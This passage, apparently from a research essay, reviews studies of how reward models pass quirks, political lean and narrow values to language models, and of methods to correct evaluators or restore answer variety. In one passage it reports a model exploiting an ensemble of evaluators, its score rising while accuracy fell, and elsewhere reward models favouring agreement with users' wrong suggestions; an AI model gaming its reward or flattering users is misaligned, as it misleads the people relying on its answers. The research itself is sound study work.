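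Preference data can shrink this inherited difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. But a reward model built on Qwen, which favored communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Two reward models from another team had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may also have preserved the model's values.

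Love and freedom are both acceptable answers, and the preference recurs across many versions of the question. If two reward models learned from the same comparisons but rank values differently, at least one misrepresents the raters' preferences. That makes this one of the better examples of a quirk, although nobody asked the raters to choose between love and freedom, so one family of reward models could match their preferences by luck.

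Reward models that companies build from their own language models could therefore inherit different values. This inheritance could push different companies' models in the same direction only if most base models share a value, perhaps the general preference for words like "love".

### Whose survey answers score well?

A one-word answer says little about politics, so other researchers have given reward models survey questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven older open reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Elle had each reward model score every answer option and converted the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses. For questions with ordered options, the agreement between a reward model and a group of people is

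$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N - 1}$$

averaged over the questions. *N* is the number of options, and *W* is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group chooses the first of five options and the reward model puts all its probability on the second, *A* is 0.75.

The overall level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. But the reward models tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for groups divided by income (0.91) or political party (0.83) and close to zero for groups divided by citizenship (0.05). On average, the reward models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

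Elle treats the common order as a bias that the reward models share, but it could also arise if the models had hardly any opinions. Suppose a reward model gives equal scores to a question's three ordered options. If one group splits 40-30-30 and another splits 80-10-10, the model's agreement is 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second. Any other indifferent reward model would rank the groups the same way, because the first group is more evenly divided. To show that reward models share opinions, researchers would need to compare which options the models score highest.

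In earlier work, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at political lean. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they used GPT-3.5 to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic, style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, but the gap varied by topic. In their regression, left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 higher on climate change, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 higher on taxation.

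Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to distinguish true statements from false ones, using four datasets of facts from which they had removed the very little political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward models still favored left-leaning statements. Word patterns shared by true and left-leaning statements could explain this for one dataset but not for the other three, and they left the cause open. All the truth-trained models started from one family of base models, Pythia, and may have inherited the lean from it, in which case the 12 results are less independent than they look. On topics such as climate change, a reward model might also score one side higher because its statements are more accurate, which would be a judgment of quality.

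Both studies included UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model. One study found a lean to the left, and the other found the most agreement with a region that usually votes conservative. These results don't necessarily conflict, but they show how much a reward model's apparent politics depends on the test. All of these reward models are several years old, so they are poor evidence about the evaluators companies use today.

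### The opinions of finished models

Finished models have shared a lean to the left for some years. According to Fulay and colleagues, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models started further to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. This makes base models a less likely source of the lean, but it doesn't show that evaluators caused it, because fine-tuning also includes example answers.

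Newer evidence covers more countries and uses everyday requests. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 requests that people might make of a chatbot, such as for travel advice or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among an answer by Llama 3.3, a balanced answer, and an answer from each end of one dimension of values. For most requests, that dimension was one of two from the World Values Survey, which run from traditional and religious values to secular ones and from physical and economic security to self-expression.

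People's average scores centered on the balanced answer and spread widely in every direction. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. When a model wrote four answers to a request, the four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that emphasized security only 30% of the time. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some became more traditional in Hindi.

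Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's scores. That figure counts everyone at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores on those dimensions, including people further out than any model. However, the survey also makes people look more varied than they are. Each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices, and someone who chose at random among the three written answers would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The main analysis also leaves out cases where people chose Llama's answer, which is what a model would actually have written. These problems affect the spread of people's scores more than the distance between the centers of people's and models' scores, so the models' shared lean is probably real.

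If companies' raters resembled these participants, a reward model that accurately learned their majority preference would favor balanced answers, so the models' lean must come from unrepresentative raters, inaccurate evaluators or some other stage of training. Zhang and colleagues point out that evaluators may also have trouble learning what people want because language models write the answers that raters compare. If none of the four answers to someone in mourning mentions faith, religious raters can't show they would have preferred one that did. An evaluator trained on their choices won't learn to reward such an answer, so the next model is no more likely to write one.

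How often a model departs from its usual view is a separate question, and the main problem there seems to extend beyond opinions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer 100 Pew survey questions as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. To measure the distance between the model's answers and the public's, they added up the absolute differences in each option's share and halved the total. If the public splits 50-30-20 and a model always chooses the first option, the distance is 0.5.

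Pooling the answers of the 100 simulated people gave an average distance of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when Jang and colleagues asked the model to estimate how the public had answered. The model could therefore estimate the range of public opinion fairly well, even though its individual answers failed to reproduce it. For a subset of the questions, the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were identical. A real person would also repeat many answers, but the description of each simulated person fits many real people who disagree with one another.

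The same failure occurs when no opinion is involved. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. An evaluator's political preferences can't explain that error. Whatever causes it could also make a model repeat one view on immigration, regardless of which view it is.

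Evaluators may still contribute to this concentration, since training can turn a narrow majority into a nearly unanimous answer. Jang and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 2 through its training on five simple tasks of this kind, such as flipping a fair coin. The distance from the requested probabilities rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. SFT and DPO added nearly equal amounts. But the distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and finished versions of a Mistral model whose developer describes only SFT. A model can evidently settle on one answer without being trained on an evaluator's scores.

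### Changing the evaluator alone

To show that evaluators push models toward an opinion, researchers have to change what the evaluator prefers, keep everything else the same, and measure the trained model's opinions. Few have done so. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came close in *Value Drifts*, a study of when models acquire their opinions. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic.

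SFT changed the models' opinions quickly. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same base model became more supportive of immigration after training on Alpaca, a set of examples written by a language model. Both changes matched the training data, in which 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. This fits the results from Olmo 3, which lost most of its variety on value-laden prompts during SFT.

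Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further on two common preference datasets and concluded that this hardly changed the models' opinions. Their figures for UltraFeedback, one of the two, suggest a somewhat larger effect. The table shows how much the probability of each stance changed under three training methods. SimPO is similar to DPO but uses no reference model.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
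|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate change, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change, oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Neutral answers became less common in every case. On climate change, PPO and SimPO made the model more supportive and DPO made it more opposed, even though all three used the same comparisons. Which way a model's opinions move therefore depends on the training method, not just the preferences in the dataset.

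The changes may have been modest because the winning and losing answers in these datasets usually took the same side and differed in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against a position. They trained one copy of the model with the supportive answers marked as winners and another with the labels reversed. DPO strengthened support for immigration by 0.53 when supportive answers won and moved the model partway toward opposition when they lost. PPO hardly changed the model's position in either case, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In their tests, a smaller β allowed larger changes.

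In a second experiment, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) changed the scores themselves. In *From Constitutions to Control*, they built a reward from separate ratings of an answer's qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and how strongly it argues for liberal or conservative positions. They increased the weight on conservative argument and reduced the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For each setting of the weights, they used the reward to select the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, then fine-tuned a model on the selected answers.

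All three models that Gaebler and colleagues tested, from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, became more conservative as the weight increased, including on topics absent from the training. At the extremes, two of the three matched or went beyond the most liberal and most conservative existing models used for comparison. If several companies' evaluators had the same political preference, their models could plausibly come to share it.

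Gaebler and colleagues chose a political preference and varied its strength, so their results don't show how strong such preferences are in ordinary reward models. They also used the reward only to select examples for SFT. Reinforcement learning may not have passed on the preference equally well, since PPO had a small effect in the other experiment. Neither experiment measured whether the models' views became more repetitive.

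### Balance by design

Models might also agree on contested topics because their developers want them to be neutral. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Its rules include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", as listed by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Both are defaults that a user can override. Anthropic wants people who ask Claude about politics to get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Developers also face outside pressure. Anthropic publicized its neutrality in November 2025 while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", Fortune (2025) reported.

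These policies may affect models from companies that never adopted them. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that its neutral examples reflect OpenAI's model at the time. The Llama model trained on those examples became more neutral without any instruction from Meta.

A neutrality policy is a weaker explanation for the lean that Zhang and colleagues found. Most of their requests were everyday ones, and a rule about political balance doesn't cover whether a model should mention faith when comforting someone. If a company did apply a policy of balance to such requests, the policy should have moved the models toward the balanced answers that most people's scores centered on.

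Asking for each side of an argument separately can help distinguish the two explanations. A model that follows a neutrality policy should argue either side equally well, while a model trained with a one-sided evaluator may argue one side better. Anthropic uses such paired requests to measure political bias, and its score also reflects how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The company concedes that people disagree about how to define and measure political bias.

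Developers have to train a model even to be neutral, and they do so partly with evaluators. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of desired traits, some of which concern political even-handedness. A reward for balance isn't arbitrary if it works as the developer intended, but the evaluator may apply the rule unevenly. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to the Model Spec and warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

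Gaebler and colleagues had three models rank answers according to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, which discourages flattery and excessive agreement with users. They then estimated how much each model's rankings rewarded or penalized that behavior. Gemma's rankings rewarded it, Qwen's did little of either, and those of OpenAI's open model penalized it. Companies could therefore adopt identical rules and still have evaluators that interpret them differently and push their models in different directions.

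## Correcting the evaluator

If a quirk in an evaluator gives a model a habit, removing the quirk and training the model again should remove the habit. Researchers could therefore use any method of correcting an evaluator to test whether the quirk causes the habit. They would train two copies of a model, one with the original evaluator and one with the corrected version, and compare how varied the copies' good answers are.

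The most detailed studies of such corrections did not test how training a language model with a corrected reward model affects the variety of its answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models but trained no language model with them. Fein and colleagues used corrected reward models to choose among a language model's answers, which leaves the language model unchanged. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did train language models and measured the answers' length, accuracy and confidence, but they did not measure how varied the answers were.

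Even a perfect correction might change a model's most common answer without adding variety. The three metaphors had scores of 1.00 for the river, 1.05 for the thief and 1.10 for the weaver. At β = 0.01, the ideal solution gave the weaver 99% of the time. If a quirk had added 0.10 to the weaver's score and a developer removed it, the thief would have the highest score, and the ideal solution would give it more than 98% of the time. An experiment would have to measure whether the model stopped overusing the old answer and whether it started overusing a new one.

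### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preferences by training them on added comparisons in which the answer with the favored feature loses, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. To correct a preference for jargon, they took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had jargon. They had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

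The corrected reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the edited version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery somewhat less often, so the new pairs corrected preferences that were not excessive.

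The method can overcorrect because the feature always loses in the added pairs. In the original data, the answer with jargon won about 544 of every 1,000 comparisons in which only one answer had it. Adding 88 pairs per 1,000 in which jargon loses would balance the wins and losses. Adding many more would teach the reward model to penalize jargon, and a consistent penalty can give a language model a recognizable style just as a bonus can. A developer who wanted the reward model to ignore jargon could add it to winning answers as often as to losing ones.

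### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. To find how the model represents length, they compared these lists for padded and short versions of the same correct solutions. The average difference between the two groups, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction *p*. They then removed the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

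$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the setting they normally used, nothing along *p* remains. This is called null-space projection.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and padding changed them by (3, 4) on average. Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives *p* = (0.6, 0.8). If a short answer has *h* = (2, 1), then *p* · *h* is 2, and subtracting 2*p* leaves (0.8, −0.6). The padded version has *h* = (5, 5), so *p* · *h* is 7, and subtracting 7*p* also leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the score is 0.2 times the first number plus 0.1 times the second, padding raised it from 0.5 to 1.5 before the projection, and both versions score 0.1 afterward.

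The table shows how much padding or hedging the right answer changed each reward model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Padding, before | Padding, after | Hedging, before | Hedging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
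| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

The projection nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging and usually greatly reduced the effect of padding. It was less reliable at reducing the effect of option order. On math questions, the DeBERTa model's preference for the last option fell from 37 points to 9, but the Skywork Llama model's preference for the first option fell only from 24 to 19. Average accuracy on REWARDBENCH 2 dropped by less than a point in each case.

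Projection can also shrink the scores, which would make a test of variety misleading. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average score gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. The ideal solution depends on scores divided by β, so this has roughly the same effect as making β four times as large. A language model trained with the corrected scores would probably give more varied answers even if hedging had nothing to do with the original sameness. Researchers would need to rescale the corrected scores before comparing that model with one trained on the original scores.

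Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. On one set of questions, projection lowered the Skywork Qwen 8B model's rate of accepting a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the rate of accepting a right suggestion, when the model would have been wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so subtracting one also removes the other.

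Fein and colleagues also think that projection can't correct a preference for a particular model's style, because style is too entangled with content. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not test whether removing a style direction changes the scores. Instead, they trained a simple classifier to recognize style from the reward models' internal numbers, and it ranked a random pair of answers correctly 66% to 85% of the time. After they removed one direction, the rate fell to between 53% and 62%, where 50% is guessing. They found a similar pattern for the order of options, yet they count that as correctable. Whether a style preference can be corrected matters for sameness between models, because all five reward models favored answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's.

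### When an average correction fails

A correction can look successful across many answers but fail when the reward model has to choose among answers to one prompt. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a curve of score against length across many prompts, then subtracts the curve's value from each answer's score. Across all prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037.

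Lamparth and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. For open-ended prompts, the table shows the correlation between length and score within these groups of 64.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Huang's correction | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
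| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 |

Huang's correction made length matter more in three of the four newer reward models, giving short answers the advantage. On math problems, it made length matter more in all four, but gave long answers the advantage. The effect on the quality of the chosen answers was usually small. Projection did better, perhaps because Fein and colleagues found the length direction by comparing answers to the same prompt.

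The average correction can create a preference between answers that the reward model scored equally. Suppose one prompt gets answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another gets answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 3. Within each prompt, length doesn't affect the score. Across all four answers, though, the best-fitting line rises by 0.006 per word, because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but it leaves the shorter answer to each prompt scoring 0.6 higher. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution would turn this gap into odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the shorter answer.

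Checking the correction within prompts would catch this error, but a correction that passes may still have side effects in training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such effects, because they depend on which features go together in the answers the language model writes. For example, removing a bonus for length will make the model less accurate if its longer answers tend to be more accurate, but will help if they tend to be less accurate. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another.

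Lamparth and colleagues observed a side effect of penalizing length when they trained a small Llama model with GRPO and one of Skywork's reward models. With the strongest penalty, which subtracted 0.08 from the score for every token, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score low. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since it varied a lot among the four training runs. But if several companies penalized length in this way, their models could all become overconfident as they stopped writing too much.

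### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, and hope that their errors cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limits of this with a standard formula. If *J* reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

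$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{J}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below half. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information, which by the same calculation corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

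Afrin and Shihab prove that developers cannot detect an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble by looking at the scores alone. If every reward model adds 0.05 to answers with water imagery, the scores are the same as they would be if water imagery really made answers 0.05 better. To distinguish these cases, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings.

Judging from the formula, an ensemble could therefore make a model less repetitive on individual prompts but more uniform in style across prompts. In the earlier example with water imagery, noise in the scores made one answer at least 29 times as likely as the other on half of the prompts. Averaging five reward models with independent noise reduces that ratio from 29 to 4.5. If each reward model also adds 0.05 for water, the average keeps that bonus but loses most of the noise that sometimes outweighed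 it, so the trained model favors water on 99% of prompts instead of 84%. If several companies used ensembles, their models might lose their individual quirks but keep the ones they share.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists remained common when they trained a model on the average of five reward models. But ensembles worked better when the reward models came from separately trained base models than when they shared one, so mixing reward models built on Gemma and Llama might cancel some of their inherited preferences for "Love" and "Freedom".

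Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average, which penalizes answers on which the reward models disagree. This is a sensible protection against errors, but it could reduce variety, because reward models disagree more about answers unlike those in their training data. Suppose the river and the weaver both average 1.0, but the weaver's five scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 while the river's are identical. The river's adjusted score is then 0.1 higher, and at β = 0.05 the ideal solution makes the river about seven times as likely as the weaver if the two were equally likely to begin with.

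A model can also learn to exploit an ensemble of evaluators. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators at first became more accurate at math. With more training, its accuracy fell while their combined score kept rising.

### Recording ties

Corrections and ensembles still give each answer a single score, and developers still fit most reward models to forced choices. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two statistical models of ties to DPO. One is Rao and Kupper's. In the other, which Davidson published in 1970, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning. One way to write it is

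$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}$$

where ν reflects how readily raters call a tie. When the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is ν/(2 + ν).

Recording ties doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer together. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call the river and the weaver equal, 22 prefer the river and 18 prefer the weaver. Davidson's model fits this pair exactly with a gap of log(22/18), or 0.20. If the raters had to choose and the 60 split evenly, the river would win 52 to 48, and the Bradley–Terry gap would be only 0.08. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution turns the first gap into odds of 7.4 to 1 and the second into 2.2 to 1. Unless the developer raises β to compensate, the reward model trained with ties would produce the less varied language model.

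Ties are more useful when each pair has only one rater, as many do. A forced choice between equally good answers records an arbitrary winner, while a tie pulls their scores together. A tie has a more direct effect in DPO, where an answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability in the reference model. Two answers therefore have equal scores when training has not changed the ratio of their probabilities. If the river was 2.5 times as likely as the weaver in the reference model, a recorded tie between them pushes training to preserve that ratio.

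*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies Rao and Kupper's model during reinforcement learning instead. A model's answers to one prompt compete in a tournament that allows ties, and each answer's reward is its estimated strength minus a penalty for length. If all the answers tied and had the same length, they would get equal rewards, so training would not favor any of them.

Suitable data has been scarce. Liu and colleagues proposed training reward models on ties but had no human dataset that recorded ties. The Infinity-Chat ratings could now help, because raters could mark two answers as similar.

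Researchers who build evaluators often treat ties as a defect. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests evaluators of research ideas, counts fewer ties as better. Judges limited to whole-number ratings often gave exact ties on more than 40% to 60% of comparisons, while the project's own reward models did so on about 1% or fewer. Favoring fewer ties makes sense when one idea is better, but it would also favor a reward model that gives different scores to equally good metaphors. Whole-number ratings don't fully solve the problem either, because rounding erases the gap between 6.6 and 7.4 but widens the gap between 7.49 and 7.51 to a full point.

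### Predicting a range of ratings

Some newer reward models predict how ratings of an answer would be distributed, so they can distinguish an answer that everyone considers average from one that half the raters love and half hate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested this on answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The predicted distributions had multiple peaks more often when the raters disagreed strongly.

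Comparisons alone often can't determine such a distribution. If the river wins 60% of the time, its average rating could be slightly higher with the ratings close together, or much higher with the ratings widely spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels of each answer's quality. Predicting the distribution does little for variety if the developer then trains on its average, because that is again a single score.

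*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping several reward models and training a separate language model with each. The reward models should disagree in the same proportions as people do. If 60% of people prefer the river and 40% the weaver, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer the river. If a company then picked a language model at random for each request, using the same weights, it could give the two metaphors in about those proportions, even if each language model always used the same one. If it instead assigned each user permanently to one language model, the metaphor would still vary between users, but someone who asked again would probably get the same one.

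## Changing the training objective or the prompt

Developers can also keep the same evaluator and change how training uses its scores, or change how they prompt the finished model. Several such methods restore variety, but most of them also counteract other causes of narrowing, so their success doesn't by itself show that the scores narrowed the model.

### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) by working backward from the ideal solution of training with a KL penalty. In that solution, a rare answer can be as likely as a common one if its score is higher by exactly the right amount. MARA supplies that amount in three steps.

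1. The developer chooses a threshold, τ, and treats every answer that scores at least τ as good. When the range of scores is unknown, τ can be an upper percentile of each batch.
2. The algorithm finds the good answer with the highest reference probability and makes it the anchor, *z*.
3. Answers below τ keep their scores, while every good answer *y* gets a new one:

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

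With this score, the ideal solution gives each good answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar{R}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *y*, so all the good answers become equally likely. The table applies this to the three metaphors for time, with τ at 1.00 and the river as the anchor.

| Metaphor | Reference model | Score | New score, β = 0.1 | New score, β = 0.01 | Ideal share before, β = 0.01 | Ideal share after |
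|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.01% | 33.3% |
| Thief | 30% | 1.05 | 1.051 | 1.005 | 1% | 33.3% |
| Weaver | 20% | 1.10 | 1.092 | 1.009 | 99% | 33.3% |

At β = 0.1, MARA barely changes the scores, which already gave the three metaphors nearly equal shares. At β = 0.01, it cuts the weaver's lead over the river from 0.10 to 0.009.

MARA discards the evaluator's ranking of the good answers. That loses nothing of value if a quirk put the weaver ahead, but if the weaver really is the better metaphor, two thirds of users now get a worse one. The developer can't tell from the scores which is the case. The evaluator's scores also still determine which answers pass the threshold, so a quirk that pushes an acceptable answer just below it can nearly eliminate that answer. For example, if the developer raises τ to 1.05, the thief becomes the anchor and the river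 keeps its old score. At β = 0.01, the river's share then falls to 0.6%, and the other two get 49.7% each.

MARA also corrects both the evaluator's ranking and the reference model's preference for common answers. A simpler version could separate the two effects by giving every good answer the anchor's score without correcting the reference model's preference. In the example, this would return the metaphors to 50%, 30% and 20%. Any variety gained that way would come from ignoring the evaluator's ranking, and any further gain from MARA would come from correcting the reference model.

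GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on picking 1 or 2 at random, a task where standard training had nearly always collapsed to one number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and followed the required format just as well. Both numbers earned the same reward, so an evaluator's preferences did not cause the collapse that MARA prevented.

They also tried MARA in their chat experiment, which trained Qwen3-1.7B with one of Skywork's reward models. The table compares it with GRPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm. In the last row, the KL penalty measures distance in the opposite direction.

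| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that MARA "improves diversity with no loss in quality". The scores support the claim about quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last row suggests a real gain. MARA's answers also varied no more in meaning than the other algorithms' answers did.

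The formula may explain this, because it makes individual texts equally likely, but not the ideas they express. If 90 good river sentences and 10 good weaver sentences pass the threshold, the ideal solution under MARA still produces a river sentence 90% of the time, though in many more wordings.

### Dividing rewards by how common an answer is

Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, divides an answer's reward by the share of answers in its group that reached the same outcome, even if their wording differs. Suppose a model writes eight metaphors, six about rivers and two about weavers, and each earns a reward of 1. Each river metaphor's reward becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each weaver metaphor's becomes 1/0.25, or 4. The average reward is now 2, so training makes weavers more common and rivers less common until the two are equal.

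When rewards differ, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

The river, thief and weaver would get 31.7%, 33.3% and 34.9%. Unlike MARA, this keeps the evaluator's ranking, but a 10% higher reward makes an answer only 10% more likely. Quirks in the scores would still affect which answers are likely, but much less.

This method works only if a reward of zero has a fixed meaning. Suppose there is also a bad answer with a reward of 0, so the formula gives it zero probability. Adding 10 to every score from a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't change what the scores mean, but it would raise the bad answer's probability to 23%. The method therefore suits rewards from a program that checks answers better than it suits scores from a reward model. A developer would also need a way to recognize that two differently worded sentences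 are both river metaphors.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which many answers fit the same evidence. The table shows the share of all valid answers that each trained model found.

| Training method | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

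The gains are large, though the method can be hard to tune. It counts any answer's share below a chosen floor as equal to the floor, so that very rare answers don't get enormous rewards. With the floor at 0.2, the model found 43.9% of the causal diagrams with groups of 16 answers, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

Logic determines whether an answer fits the evidence in these puzzles, so a reward model's preferences can't explain why models trained with GRPO kept giving the same few answers. A smaller experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that GRPO favors outcomes that can be reached in more ways. They trained a model to move across a grid toward either of two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With GRPO, the model reached both goals early in training but ended up going almost always to the one with 35 paths. With the scaled version,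 it kept visiting both. If there are more good ways to phrase a river metaphor than a weaver metaphor, ordinary training might favor rivers for the same reason.

### Rewarding difference

Other methods reward the model for giving different answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DivPO, which changes only how developers choose pairs for DPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt. The winner is the answer least like the others among those above a quality threshold, and the loser is the most typical answer among those below a threshold. If two answers both score well, they are never paired with each other, so the evaluator's preference between them has no effect.

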